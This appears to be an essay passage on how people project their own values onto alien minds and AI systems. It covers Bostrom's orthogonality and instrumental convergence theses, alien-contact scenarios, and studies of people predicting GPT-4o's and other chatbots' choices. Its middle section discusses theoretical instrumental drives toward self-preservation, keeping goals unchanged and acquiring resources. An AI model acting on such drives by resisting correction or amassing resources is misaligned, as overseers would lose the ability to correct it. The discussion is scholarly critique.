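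Humans occupy very little of the space of possible minds. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because we are used to comparing humans with each other, but someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion in 2008, in a passage that J. Dmitri Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined a map on which one tiny circle contains all humans, a larger but still tiny circle contains all biological life, and the rest is the space of minds in general. He wrote that the size of this space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

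Yudkowsky's favourite examples of the error come from fiction. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, he mocks television aliens who look like people with a little latex on their faces. Bostrom repeats Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers on which a giant insect-like monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably never asked whether such a creature would find her attractive. They treated her attractiveness as something any observer would notice, when it depends on the observer. People can make the same mistake about values such as loyalty or kindness, where it is harder to notice.

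But knowing which minds are possible doesn't tell us which are likely. Nearly every book in a library is readable, even though nearly all possible sequences of letters are gibberish, because writers don't choose letters at random. Minds likewise come from evolution, design or training, and each process may produce only a small part of what is possible. We also can't infer what most minds value from Yampolskiy's point that there are infinitely many possible minds. There may be infinitely many that value loyalty and infinitely many that don't, so "most minds" has no clear meaning until someone decides how to weight them.

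Sloman later paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", the sets of requirements that a design has to meet. He thought that many different designs can succeed, but that each succeeds relative to some niche. This is a reason to doubt both that any one human trait is inevitable and that a mind could have just any traits. The space of designs is too large for us to assume that other minds must be like ours, but its size barely constrains *b*.

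### Does intelligence bring values with it?

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An agent wants final goals for their own sake, and instrumental goals because they help it achieve something else. If the thesis is right, we can't expect a mind to value knowledge or kindness for its own sake just because it is highly intelligent.

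Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind can use that skill to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and becoming better at planning does not make it value the counting less. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

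The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. It doesn't depend on Hume, though, because even if beliefs alone could motivate an agent, a strong enough existing desire might override them. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but such a man could still be very good at planning his week.

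The main objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral facts. This reply saves the thesis, but it defines intelligence so narrowly that we can no longer infer from the thesis whether the intelligent minds that actually exist would tend to have that faculty too.

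Human beings also don't fit neatly with the idea that goals are separate from thinking. People revise what they care about as they learn and reflect, and often can't say whether they have discovered an old value or acquired a new one. Bostrom discusses people who don't care much for children now but decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Minds whose goals shift like this might drift towards some values more than others as they become more capable.

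The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that all of them are easy to build. It removes one reason for a high *b*, that intelligence guarantees the value, but other reasons might still apply.

### What natural selection would repeat

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum thinks we can infer a good deal about life elsewhere from life on Earth. In the Quanta interview *Arik Kershenbaum on Why Alien Life May Be Like Life on Earth* (2021), he describes evolution as a universal law of nature, like gravity. His main evidence is convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages develop similar features because they face similar problems. Birds and bats, for example, evolved flight separately. In a passage from his book quoted by BookPage, he calls the repeated evolution of intelligence "a compelling indication" that alien animals will evolve it too.

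In *Darwin's aliens*, Levin, Scott and colleagues are more cautious about predicting alien traits from how often they evolved on Earth. Eye-like organs have evolved at least 40 times, but all on one planet, and no theory rules out eyeless aliens. They prefer to reason from the conditions for natural selection: offspring resemble their parents, individuals differ, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. They argue that without these conditions, nothing much more complicated than a self-copying molecule could arise unless something else designed it.

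From that starting point they predict that complex aliens will have evolved through a few large steps in which separate units began to cooperate and then could no longer reproduce alone, as happened when cells formed animals. The prediction holds whatever the aliens are made of, but it is very general. According to Live Science's *What Darwin Can Tell Us About Aliens*, the theory cannot determine whether aliens would look more like E.T. or the Predator, and their values are surely harder to predict than their appearance.

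Convergent evolution can support the view that an alien would share some of our final goals. Animals eat because they are hungry, not in order to leave more descendants, and humans enjoy sweet food for its own sake. Bostrom accepts that an evolved alien might well have motives related to food, temperature, injury, predators and offspring, and that a social one might resent free-riders or care about its reputation.

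Similar selection pressures can still produce different goals. One species might protect its young because it loves them, and another because it can't bear the noise they make when they are in danger. Both motives keep the young alive, so natural selection can favour either. The theory therefore predicts behaviour better than the motives behind it.

Some values may also depend on how a species reproduces. Levin and colleagues give the example of a worker termite, who shares half her genes with each of her offspring and, on average, half with each sibling. She can therefore pass on as many genes by helping her mother breed as by breeding herself, and usually more. An intelligent species descended from animals like this might be puzzled by human ideas about personal freedom or the worth of each individual life.

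Kershenbaum claims much more than the theory supports when he tells the University of Cambridge that it would be justifiable to call intelligent aliens human if they had language, culture and "a society like ours". That condition already includes most of the resemblance. The theory can justify raising *b*, or replacing the two-thirds, for hunger, fear of injury and perhaps some form of loyalty. It gives much less reason to do so for a taste for music or a belief in equality.

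### Means that suit many ends

Any mind that acts on the world, wherever it came from, has limited time, energy and materials. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis builds on this. He argues that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

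Stephen Omohundro made a similar case in 2008, calling such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests the kind of urge humans feel. He points out that most adults have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

Even if the instrumental convergence thesis is correct, it gives us reason to expect only shared instrumental goals. Two chess players both want to control the centre of the board, but each wants it in order to beat the other. Someone who watches an alien avoid danger and gather supplies learns almost nothing about what it ultimately wants, though its behaviour may look reassuringly human.

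Gallow questions whether the thesis is correct. He first notes that people often confuse the claim that something would be useful to have with the claim that it is rational to pursue it. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would demand too much of them and would probably fail.

Gallow then tests the second claim mathematically. He models an agent whose desires are unknown by giving every possible outcome a random number for how much the agent wants it, favouring no outcome in advance. The agent chooses whichever option has the highest expected value. Gallow proves that, given any two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings it more resources.

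With more options or several steps, three biases appear:

- **Less chance.** The value of a gamble is an average of many random numbers, so it usually falls near the middle. A more certain option is more often extreme, and so more often the best of the lot (and the worst). In one of Gallow's examples, the agent has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three options and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable.
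- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose the agent can keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that makes it choose *a*. That gives three possible outcomes. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three, because two of the outcomes lie that way.
- **More choices later.** If an agent can take a prize today or wait for four others, today's prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it usually waits.

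Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Having more choices later also isn't the same as surviving. If a safe option ended the game while Russian roulette led to further choices for those who lived, his random agent would often choose Russian roulette.

These results depend heavily on treating the agent's desires about different outcomes as unrelated. Gallow's agent might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has far more orderly desires, and extra metal would usually help it. Bostrom claimed only that the instrumental goals he described serve a wide range of final goals, and he could reasonably have had orderly ones in mind.

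But Gallow can ask why anyone should expect an alien's goals to be orderly in a way humans can easily describe. He regards testing the thesis on a few goals that come to mind as an illicit form of anthropomorphism. He assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and thinks it fair to suspect that a system trained for some task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. How much convergence to expect therefore depends on how minds acquire their goals, and we can't learn that from a proof or by imagining examples.

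Goal preservation fares best of the items on Bostrom's list in Gallow's analysis, but it has other critics. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. Bostrom would presumably reply that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to drop it. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the whole argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support its more frightening conclusions.

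Instrumental convergence may still be a decent guide to agents with ambitious, long-lasting goals. Gallow describes an agent at the other extreme, which wants only to bring you a quart of milk as quickly as possible. Any time it spent amassing resources would delay the milk.

### Would wise minds agree about morality?

A more hopeful idea is that intelligent beings everywhere would come to agree about right and wrong, as they presumably would about prime numbers. Unlike instrumental convergence, such agreement would give them shared final goals, and unlike convergent evolution, it could apply to minds of any origin.

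However, it holds only if there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, capable minds tend to discover them, and the minds that discover them come to care about them. Philosophers dispute each of these claims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with moral facts, but if he is right that a mind could plan very well without grasping them, the second claim fails for at least some minds.

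Agreement among humans is weak evidence for moral convergence. Most societies condemn killing a neighbour without cause, but all of them consist of humans, so they count as roughly one observation. A group whose members killed each other freely would not last long, so natural selection and practical necessity could explain the rule whether or not it reflects a moral fact. Errors in arithmetic eventually cause practical failures, such as collapsed bridges, that push a species to correct them, but it is hard to think of anything that would correct a species whose morality was stable, useful and false.

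Even if everyone would converge on the same values, we also couldn't infer from that which values they would be. A slave owner in 1750 who expected wise aliens to share the true morality might well have expected them to approve of slavery. He would have learned nothing new about morality, because he would have inferred the aliens' view from his own, like the believer who infers God's view of the death penalty from hers.

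### Projected predictions can be true

People can correctly predict what an alien mind would want even when they are projecting, as they are often accused of doing. Suppose a man expects an alien animal to resist being killed simply because he would. He is projecting, but he is probably right, because natural selection gives most animals a strong tendency to avoid death. Rejecting his prediction because of how he arrived at it would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

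The charge of projection is partly right. If the man would have made the same prediction whatever aliens were like, his confidence is no evidence about them. But it doesn't show that he is wrong either, just as a clock stopped at three doesn't show that it isn't three. The probability of his prediction should be whatever we had reason to think it was before considering his confidence. That probability is high for the alien's resistance to being killed and, with *q* at 0.1 and *b* at 5%, about 11% for its loyalty to friends.

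A prediction that aliens will be nothing like us also needs reasons, both for a low *q* and for a low *b*. Someone who expects aliens to be ruthless may have a human model in mind, such as a conquering army. If so, they are projecting too, but from a different human example than people who expect aliens to be like us.

People can also project their values onto an alien mind first and find respectable reasons afterwards. We can check for this by asking whether they accept the other conclusions those reasons support. For example, natural selection may well favour loyalty within a group, but it can also favour hostility to outsiders. Someone who cites natural selection to argue that aliens would be loyal, but ignores it when considering whether they would be warlike, is probably still projecting her own values.

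## What have people assumed extraterrestrials would want?

Astronomers have listened for signals from other civilisations since 1960 without confirming one, so nobody has been able to check any prediction about what aliens want. People commonly predict that aliens would be peaceful, would conquer or exploit us, would attack first out of fear, or would not care about us. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) complain in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* that writers often settle on one scenario because of their own "hopes and fears". They instead describe a wide range of scenarios, without estimating how likely any of them is.

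A prediction that began as a hope or a fear may still have a good argument behind it. Similarly, someone who projects his own wish to live onto an alien animal is probably right that the animal wants to live.

### Old civilisations and peace

In Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026), Bill Diamond, who runs the SETI (search for extraterrestrial intelligence) Institute in the United States, argues that every technological civilisation will face dangers of its own making, such as climate change. He thinks one that overcomes them has probably become "fairly benevolent". Baum and colleagues cite a 1983 work by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman for the similar idea that aggressive civilisations tend to die out early, so one that lasts long enough to explore the galaxy may have outgrown its aggression.

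Part of this argument does not depend on human examples. If peaceful and aggressive civilisations arose equally often, but peaceful ones lasted 100,000 years and aggressive ones 1,000, about 99% of the civilisations existing at any given moment would be peaceful.

Calling a civilisation "aggressive" can mean that its members are hostile to one another or that they are hostile to outsiders. Self-destruction removes civilisations whose members fight each other, but one whose members live in harmony and attack outsiders might last as long as a peaceful one. So might one whose rulers crush all dissent. If hostility to outsiders doesn't shorten a civilisation's life, it will be as common among old civilisations as among young ones.

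Bill Diamond also applies the argument to any civilisation that can detect our signals. But humans can already detect radio signals from space and have not overcome climate change, so the argument works only if most listeners are much older than we are. They may well be. If civilisations typically use radio for a million years, which is a guess, the chance of finding one in its first century of radio is about 1 in 10,000.

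The psychologist Albert Harrison relies more on human history in the opening essay of Vakoch's *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014), a collection on whether aliens would help others. He contrasts a "paranoid" view, in which authoritarian societies that use threats and force last longest, with a "pronoid" view, in which democratic and cooperative societies do. He favours the second because violence on Earth has declined, democracies have been replacing authoritarian governments, and democracies do not fight one another. These are trends in one species over a short part of its history. Peace between democracies is also weak evidence of how a democracy would treat a society it considered primitive, since Britain and France ruled large colonial empires while they had elected parliaments.

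Harrison suggests that humanity may be passing through a "technological adolescence", in which dangerous technology arrives before the wisdom to use it. The idea goes back to Sagan. Guillermo Lemarchand used data on population growth, wars and the spread of democracy to estimate that our adolescence began after the Second World War and may end after the middle of this century. He inferred that civilisations able to signal between stars last at least 150 to 200 years on average.

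The anthropologist Kathryn Denning objects to this step in *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006). She points out that adolescence is a metaphor based on human biology, and that it makes little sense to measure a stage of alien history in Earth years. The metaphor also suggests a happy ending, because most adolescents grow up.

The survival argument may owe something to the Cold War, when SETI began. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) suggests that this timing may have prompted the field's interest in existential threats. Scientists who feared a nuclear war could easily imagine that aliens had faced the same danger.

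Before co-writing the 2011 scenario analysis, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed a different reason to expect peaceful aliens, which they call the Sustainability Solution. At 1% growth a year, a civilisation's demand for resources multiplies about 21,000 times in a thousand years. The volume of space it can reach grows much more slowly, even if its ships travel at light speed. Civilisations that keep growing exponentially should therefore collapse, leaving those that have limited their growth and so have less reason to take Earth's resources.

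The limit on growth comes from geometry, so it applies to aliens whatever they value. The conclusion that survivors will be gentle is less certain, as Baum and colleagues accept. A civilisation could expand only as fast as its resources permit and still destroy us if we were in the way.

Baum and colleagues recommend that humans limit their growth and greenhouse gas emissions, partly so that aliens watching our atmosphere don't take us for a threat. They also follow their reasoning to conclusions they presumably dislike, including sustainable aliens who destroy us. They would be less likely to do this if they were only projecting their own environmental concerns onto aliens.

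### Would kind aliens be kind to us?

According to its publisher, Vakoch's collection examines a basic assumption of SETI, that extraterrestrials will send messages for our benefit. In the book's foreword, the astronomer Frank Drake admits that humans are the only intelligent altruists we know of and calls it "very dangerous" to draw conclusions from a sample of one. He then looks to other animals for support. He argues that every planet's limited surface limits its resources, so living things will compete and evolve, and that evolution on Earth has produced altruism in many species.

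However, Drake's examples include penguins that shelter their young and birds that fight off predators to feed their chicks. Natural selection can easily favour helping one's own offspring without producing a species that spends energy on strangers around another star.

Rolston (2014) suggests in *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. Even if it is, aliens would still have to discover it and care about it.

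Aliens with admirable values could also harm us. Baum and colleagues distinguish "selfish" civilisations, which value only their own lives or welfare, from "universalist" ones, which value the same things wherever they occur. A universalist civilisation that wanted as many living beings as possible might decide that Earth's resources could support more beings without us. One that valued a variety of civilisations might destroy ours if it expected us to spread and wipe out others. People associate universal concern with peace because humans have similar needs, so helping everyone rarely requires getting rid of anyone.

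This analysis treats an alien civilisation as trying to maximise value, which is how some human economists and philosophers describe rational choice. Real aliens may not think that way. The examples still show that a civilisation could be impartially kind without being kind to humans.

### Columbus as a forecast

The physicist Stephen Hawking thought contact could be devastating. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) reports his warning that aliens who had used up their own planet might live in massive ships and look for other planets to conquer and colonise. He compared such a visit to Columbus's arrival in America and remarked that "we only have to look at ourselves" to see how intelligent life might develop. The geographer Jared Diamond had reasoned the same way in 1999. He argued that people who met unfamiliar humans or apes had killed, infected, displaced or enslaved them,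 so it was naive, even dangerous, for astronomers to announce our presence.

Part of this prediction does not depend on human history. Humans have had radio for little more than a century and cannot travel between stars, so anyone who can reach us almost certainly has better technology and could probably conquer us. But it doesn't follow that they would want to, and both Hawking and Jared Diamond base that motive on human behaviour.

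Columbus's successors wanted gold, land and forced labour. Aliens who can cross interstellar space would have less obvious uses for us. Baum and colleagues note that such aliens would probably have machines for labour and ways to make food, and might be unable to digest anything that lives here. Hawking's nomads might want raw materials, but they could also find metals and ice on uninhabited planets and asteroids. It is harder to rule out aliens who want to spread a religion or get rid of a future rival.

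The population of the Americas collapsed by up to 90%, according to The Space Review. Much of that disaster also came from disease, which spreads whether or not anyone intends harm, so the deaths it caused are not evidence of what aliens would want. Alien germs might be far worse, because our immune systems would never have met anything like them, or they might be unable to infect us, because they evolved separately.

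### Striking first

The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin imagined aliens who attack without greed or hatred. In *The Dark Forest* (2008), he compares the universe to a forest in which every civilisation is an armed hunter who moves quietly and shoots any other hunter he finds. His argument assumes that every civilisation wants above all to survive, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

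Two complications make trust impossible. A civilisation that discovers another cannot be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes the discoverer is peaceful, and so on without end. Rivals on Earth can talk, but civilisations 50 light years apart would wait 100 years for each answer. Waiting is also unsafe, because a weaker civilisation may advance suddenly and become the stronger one.

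Two probabilities make the logic easier to test. Let *p* be the chance that the other civilisation will destroy yours if you leave it alone. Let *s* be the chance that attacking it will get yours destroyed, because the victim survives and strikes back or because somebody else sees the attack. If you care only about survival, you should attack whenever *p* is greater than *s*. If *p* is 1% and *s* is 0.1%, you should attack even though you believe the other civilisation is 99% likely to be harmless. If *s* is 5% instead, you should leave it alone.

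Liu's conclusion therefore depends on attacks being safe for the attacker. But in his forest, a hunter who fires a gun reveals his position to all the others, so shooting becomes riskier the more hidden hunters there are.

The dark forest argument relies less on human history than Hawking's warning about alien conquerors does. Aliens with almost any long-term goal would have some reason to survive, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts, although Gallow found no such general tendency in agents with random desires. The premise that civilisations grow endlessly is more doubtful, and the Sustainability Solution contradicts it. The premise that survival outweighs everything else also rules out, without argument, a civilisation that would rather run a small risk than exterminate a harmless neighbour.

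Some people take the fact that we have heard nothing as evidence that aliens are afraid. Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* describes the suggestion that they are silent because they are terrified of something we are too primitive to imagine. But we would also hear nothing if there were no aliens nearby, or if they had no interest in radio. The silence is evidence against a galaxy full of loud civilisations, but we can't tell from it whether any quiet ones are afraid.

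In 2025, the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggested that 3I/ATLAS, an object passing through the solar system, might be technological and even hostile. *We're not prepared!* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Loeb based this on how the object moved. The Greek news site Proto Thema later confirmed in *Δεν είμαστε έτοιμοι* ("We are not ready") that it was a comet. Even if someone had built it, its path would have been weak evidence of what its builders wanted.

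### Not worth noticing

Aliens might have no interest in us. Baum and colleagues imagine them passing Earth while humans notice them as little as a sea anemone notices a scuba diver taking its photograph. They also suggest that aliens might have turned to spiritual practices or might dislike our television programmes, though these possibilities sound rather human.

Even without such comparisons, there is reason to expect indifference, because a mind can have a great many possible goals and only a few of them involve humans. Special affection or hatred for us is therefore unlikely unless something about the aliens' origins favours it.

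Baum and colleagues warn that aliens indifferent to humans could still destroy us by accident, just as humans have wiped out species without wanting to and sometimes without knowing they existed. They call contact "neutral" when it leaves humans neither better nor worse off, whatever the aliens feel.

A civilisation is also unlikely to be indifferent in the way one person can be. Most humans never think about sea anemones, but a few spend their careers studying them. Baum and colleagues point out that aliens may disagree among themselves as much as humans do, which is a problem for any prediction that "they" will be kind, greedy or afraid. Any aliens we hear from are especially likely to be unusual, because those who don't care about other civilisations have little reason to send messages.

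### Can human history count as evidence?

In *Cosmotheoros*, published posthumously in 1698, the astronomer Christiaan Huygens made a chain of inferences about Jupiter that Denning uses as a warning. He took the planet's dark spots for clouds of water, and from water he inferred rain, then plants, then animals, and then reasoning creatures who would build houses, farm, trade, fight wars and study astronomy. Huygens admitted that his whole argument would fail if one of his assumptions about planets was wrong, but he was less cautious about his assumptions about culture. Even if each of ten such steps had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be only 11%.

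Denning sees a similar habit among modern SETI scientists. She says they extrapolate more than historians or anthropologists do, and are more likely to rely on a single culture than to compare many. Comparing cultures can weaken a rule that seems universal. For example, people as intelligent as modern engineers lived with simple tools for tens of thousands of years, and some communities did so until very recently. Intelligence therefore does not always lead to advanced technology, even among humans.

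She criticizes people who treat a possible step as a necessary one, but she does not conclude that astronomers should leave the subject to anthropologists, which the historian George Basalla had implied. Nobody is an expert on alien societies, and she thinks astronomers' experience with vast scales of time and space is useful.

For SETI's purposes, the astronomer Jill Tarter defines intelligence as the ability to build and operate large transmitters. She accepts that such definitions contain human biases but says we can do nothing about them until we find another example of life. Denning replies that people can usually do at least a little about a bias. Tarter's argument is a good defence of a search strategy, since a radio telescope can only find civilisations that produce radio signals, but it does not justify any claim about what those civilisations want.

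According to NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, a group of historians and scientists who advised the agency took a middle position and recommended studying human analogies as "rough guides" rather than precise predictors. They preferred cases in which ideas had passed between cultures to cases in which people had met. If contact comes by radio, medieval scholars reading Aristotle may be a better comparison than Columbus, because ideas could influence us without a physical meeting.

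The conquest of the Americas shows that intelligent beings sometimes destroy weaker societies, so intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. But human history can't show how common such destruction is among intelligent species, because all its examples of conquest and mercy come from one species.

### The dispute over sending messages

In 1974, Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a 1,679-bit picture towards a star cluster about 21,000 light years away. The picture included a human figure, DNA and a map of the solar system. Specktor, in *I have no doubt that life is out there*, describes early fears that the message would attract "malevolent or hungry" aliens. No reply could arrive for about 42,000 years, but people have continued to argue over whether anyone should send such messages.

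*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) names three competing policies. "Assumed benevolence" means sending messages, in the expectation that they will bring a net benefit. "Precautionary malevolence" means a moratorium on sending them, in the expectation that contact will do net harm. "Preliminary neutrality" means both listening and sending until one of the two succeeds. Despite their names, these policies concern the results of contact more than aliens' motives, and the two can differ. Friendly aliens could bring a deadly disease, and hostile ones could be too far away to do harm.

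Bill Diamond told Central Florida Public Media that fear of hostile aliens is misguided. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who worked on the first rules for responding to a signal, urged caution because nobody knows how aliens would react. He can reasonably ask what we would gain by taking even a small chance of losing everything, without predicting that aliens are hostile.

That comparison also has to include what we might lose by staying silent. Baum and colleagues mention that aliens might tell us how to avoid a technological catastrophe. If we know too little to rule out an attack, we can't rule out such help either, so ignorance alone does not settle whether we should stay silent.

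Staying silent may not hide us either, because radio and television signals have been leaking from Earth for about a century and nearby aliens could already have detected them. Drake observed in his foreword that this leakage is fading as cable and weak satellite signals replace powerful transmitters. A deliberate message could therefore make more difference to whether we are detected in future, at least by aliens who cannot find us in other ways, such as through changes in our atmosphere.

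Baum and colleagues recommend that first messages contain simple mathematics and leave out information about human biology, which an enemy could use to design a weapon. This would rule out the picture of DNA that Drake sent.

Michaud adds that alien societies could change greatly during the long wait for an answer. Even a correct prediction about what they want could be out of date before our message reached them. If a civilisation was friendly when the light we see today left it, its descendants might still respond differently.

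Some objections to sending messages don't depend on what aliens want. The philosopher Chelsea Haramia asks who may speak for humanity, other species and future generations, and warns against acting without their consent. The astrophysicist Michael Garrett, who led the committee behind the 2026 version of the international rules on what to do after detecting a signal, says astronomers should let others decide whether a reply is in the whole planet's interests. Cooper (2026) reports in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that the revised rules also call for scientists to announce a discovery soon after verifying it.

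### Do people give aliens their own motives?

A few predictions openly reflect the person who makes them. John Gertz, a Hollywood producer who once chaired the SETI Institute's board, told Nautilus that "as a businessman" he thought aliens might want to trade. *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life: is there a libertarian perspective?*, an essay in Cato Unbound, suggests that rigid hierarchies have held back human science and may be doing the same on other planets. These examples are only suggestive, because anyone can collect examples that fit. A systematic test would need to include counterexamples, such as peaceful people who expect invasion and ambitious people who expect to be ignored.

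Surveys of the public have mostly addressed other questions. According to Baum and colleagues, many people around the world expect contact to benefit humanity in some way. That overall finding cannot reveal projection, because it does not show whether people with different values expect different things.

Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018), in *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, asked 501 people online to describe how they and humanity as a whole would react to the discovery of alien microbes. Another 256 people read and responded to a newspaper story about fossilised microbes in a Martian meteorite. The researchers used software to analyse the language of the responses. The first study is about social projection in the ordinary sense, because it compares how people expect to react themselves with how they expect other humans to react. Participants did not have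 to imagine what an alien might want, since microbes have no plans.

To test whether people project their values onto intelligent aliens, researchers could ask them how much they value power, cooperation or knowledge, and then how much they think an alien civilisation would value each. Nobody knows the true answers about aliens, but that matters less here than it does when students judge other students. A pacifist and a general have the same evidence about aliens, since both know that humanity includes pacifists and generals. All of humanity counts as roughly one observation about other kinds of mind, so each person's own values add almost nothing to that evidence, and the two estimates should be almost the same.

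Even a clear gap would need careful interpretation. A woman might have become a pacifist because she believes that intelligent beings eventually give up war, in which case her view of intelligence shaped her values. To test for the opposite effect, researchers could first try to change people's opinions, as in the God studies, for instance by having them write a speech for or against military spending, and then ask whether a distant civilisation would be likely to attack.

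## Do people project onto AI systems, and do AI systems project onto people?

Researchers can check people's predictions about what an AI system would value, which they can't do for an alien civilisation. They can put the same question to the system thousands of times and compare its answers with the predictions.

People can mispredict an AI system for reasons other than projection. Suppose a cautious investor expects a chatbot to choose a safe investment. She may be projecting, expecting the chatbot to choose what she would. But she may instead hold a stereotype of machines as cold and calculating. Or she may have seen the chatbot do arithmetic well and assume, as she might of a person, that it is also careful with money. A reckless investor could make the same prediction for either of the last two reasons. To detect projection, researchers have to compare the predictions of people who would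 themselves choose differently.

### Predicting GPT-4o's choices

He, Shorrer and Xia made that comparison in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). In January 2025, they recruited 300 people online in the United States and first had them make nine economic choices for small sums of money. Several were dictator games, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Another was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

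Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average when acting for a busy human user. They saw the chatbot's instructions and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of the truth. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants didn't know which model it was.

| Decision | Participants' own average | Their average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average | Slope for GPT-4o | Slope for other people |
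|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100 on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The slopes measure projection. A slope of 0.35 means that for every 10 additional tokens a participant gave away, their prediction of how many GPT-4o would give away was 3.5 tokens higher on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators' predictions of how often GPT-4o would cooperate were about 15 points higher than defectors'. The last column comes from September 2025, when 300 other people predicted the choices of fellow participants.

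As a group, participants expected GPT-4o to behave like the average person. On all nine problems, their average prediction was at least 3.9 times closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individually, participants also expected GPT-4o to choose as they had. The slope relating their own choices to their predictions was positive on all nine problems, and chance could not plausibly explain any of the nine slopes. On average, participants projected onto GPT-4o 0.87 times as strongly as onto other people.

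Participants might have remembered their own answers and repeated them, so He and colleagues also asked for a prediction about a 200-token dictator game that participants had not played. Those who had been generous in the other dictator games predicted larger gifts in this one, while willingness to gamble was much less closely related to the predictions. Simple repetition can't explain this, though someone who remembered giving 30 tokens out of 100 could have doubled the number.

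These slopes don't prove that participants reasoned badly, because GPT-4o learned from human writing, which makes a person's own choice some evidence of what it will choose. But by the rule for out-groups, projecting 0.87 times as strongly is justified only if GPT-4o's choices closely follow people's from one problem to the next. They did not, since GPT-4o gave strangers far more than people did but rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Participants had no easy way to know this, and experience with AI tools didn't seem to help, since people who used them at least two days a week predicted no more accurately than the rest.

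Projection can lead people to hand over decisions they should make themselves, as a mathematical model by He and colleagues shows. The AI in the model chooses whatever suits the average person. Someone whose ideal choice differs from the average by θ loses θ² by letting the AI decide, but if she projects with a slope of ρ, she expects to lose only (1 − ρ)²θ². With a slope of 0.4, which is typical of the experiment, she expects 36% of the real loss. People with very unusual tastes still see that the AI would choose badly for them, but those with moderately unusual tastes may miss this and end up worse off by delegating.

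The experiment leaves most questions about values open. GPT-4o was choosing for somebody else, so a participant who predicted a large gift may have thought that GPT-4o valued fairness, or only that it would assume its user did. The choices were also all economic, so the experiment doesn't show whether opponents of the death penalty expect an AI system to oppose it, or whether socialists expect one to favour higher taxes. Testing that would require the same comparison with moral and political questions.

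### Expecting a machine to be rational

In a guessing game that economists call the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess about 33, but if everyone guesses 33, about 22 is better. If all players follow this reasoning to its end, they all choose zero.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a number-choosing game for £3, first against two other students and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice fell from 29 against people to 23 against the chatbots, and the number of students choosing zero rose from 3 to 11. Six of those 11 said the chatbots would be able to reason their way to zero. Another four expected the chatbots to cooperate so that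 everyone could share the prize.

If the students had only been projecting, they would have had no reason to treat the two kinds of opponent differently. Their explanations suggest that they had a general idea of how machines behave. But every student played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the chatbots. In the three sessions where students had played several similar games before this one, the difference in averages shrank to 4.1 points, which could be due to chance.

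Some students may also have projected their own ability. Those who were good at such games chose zero against the chatbots more often than the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The number of students who were good at such games is also given as 12 in one place in the paper and 17 in another.

Both chatbots in fact chose 50. Any lower number would have beaten them, so the students who overestimated the chatbots lost nothing by it.

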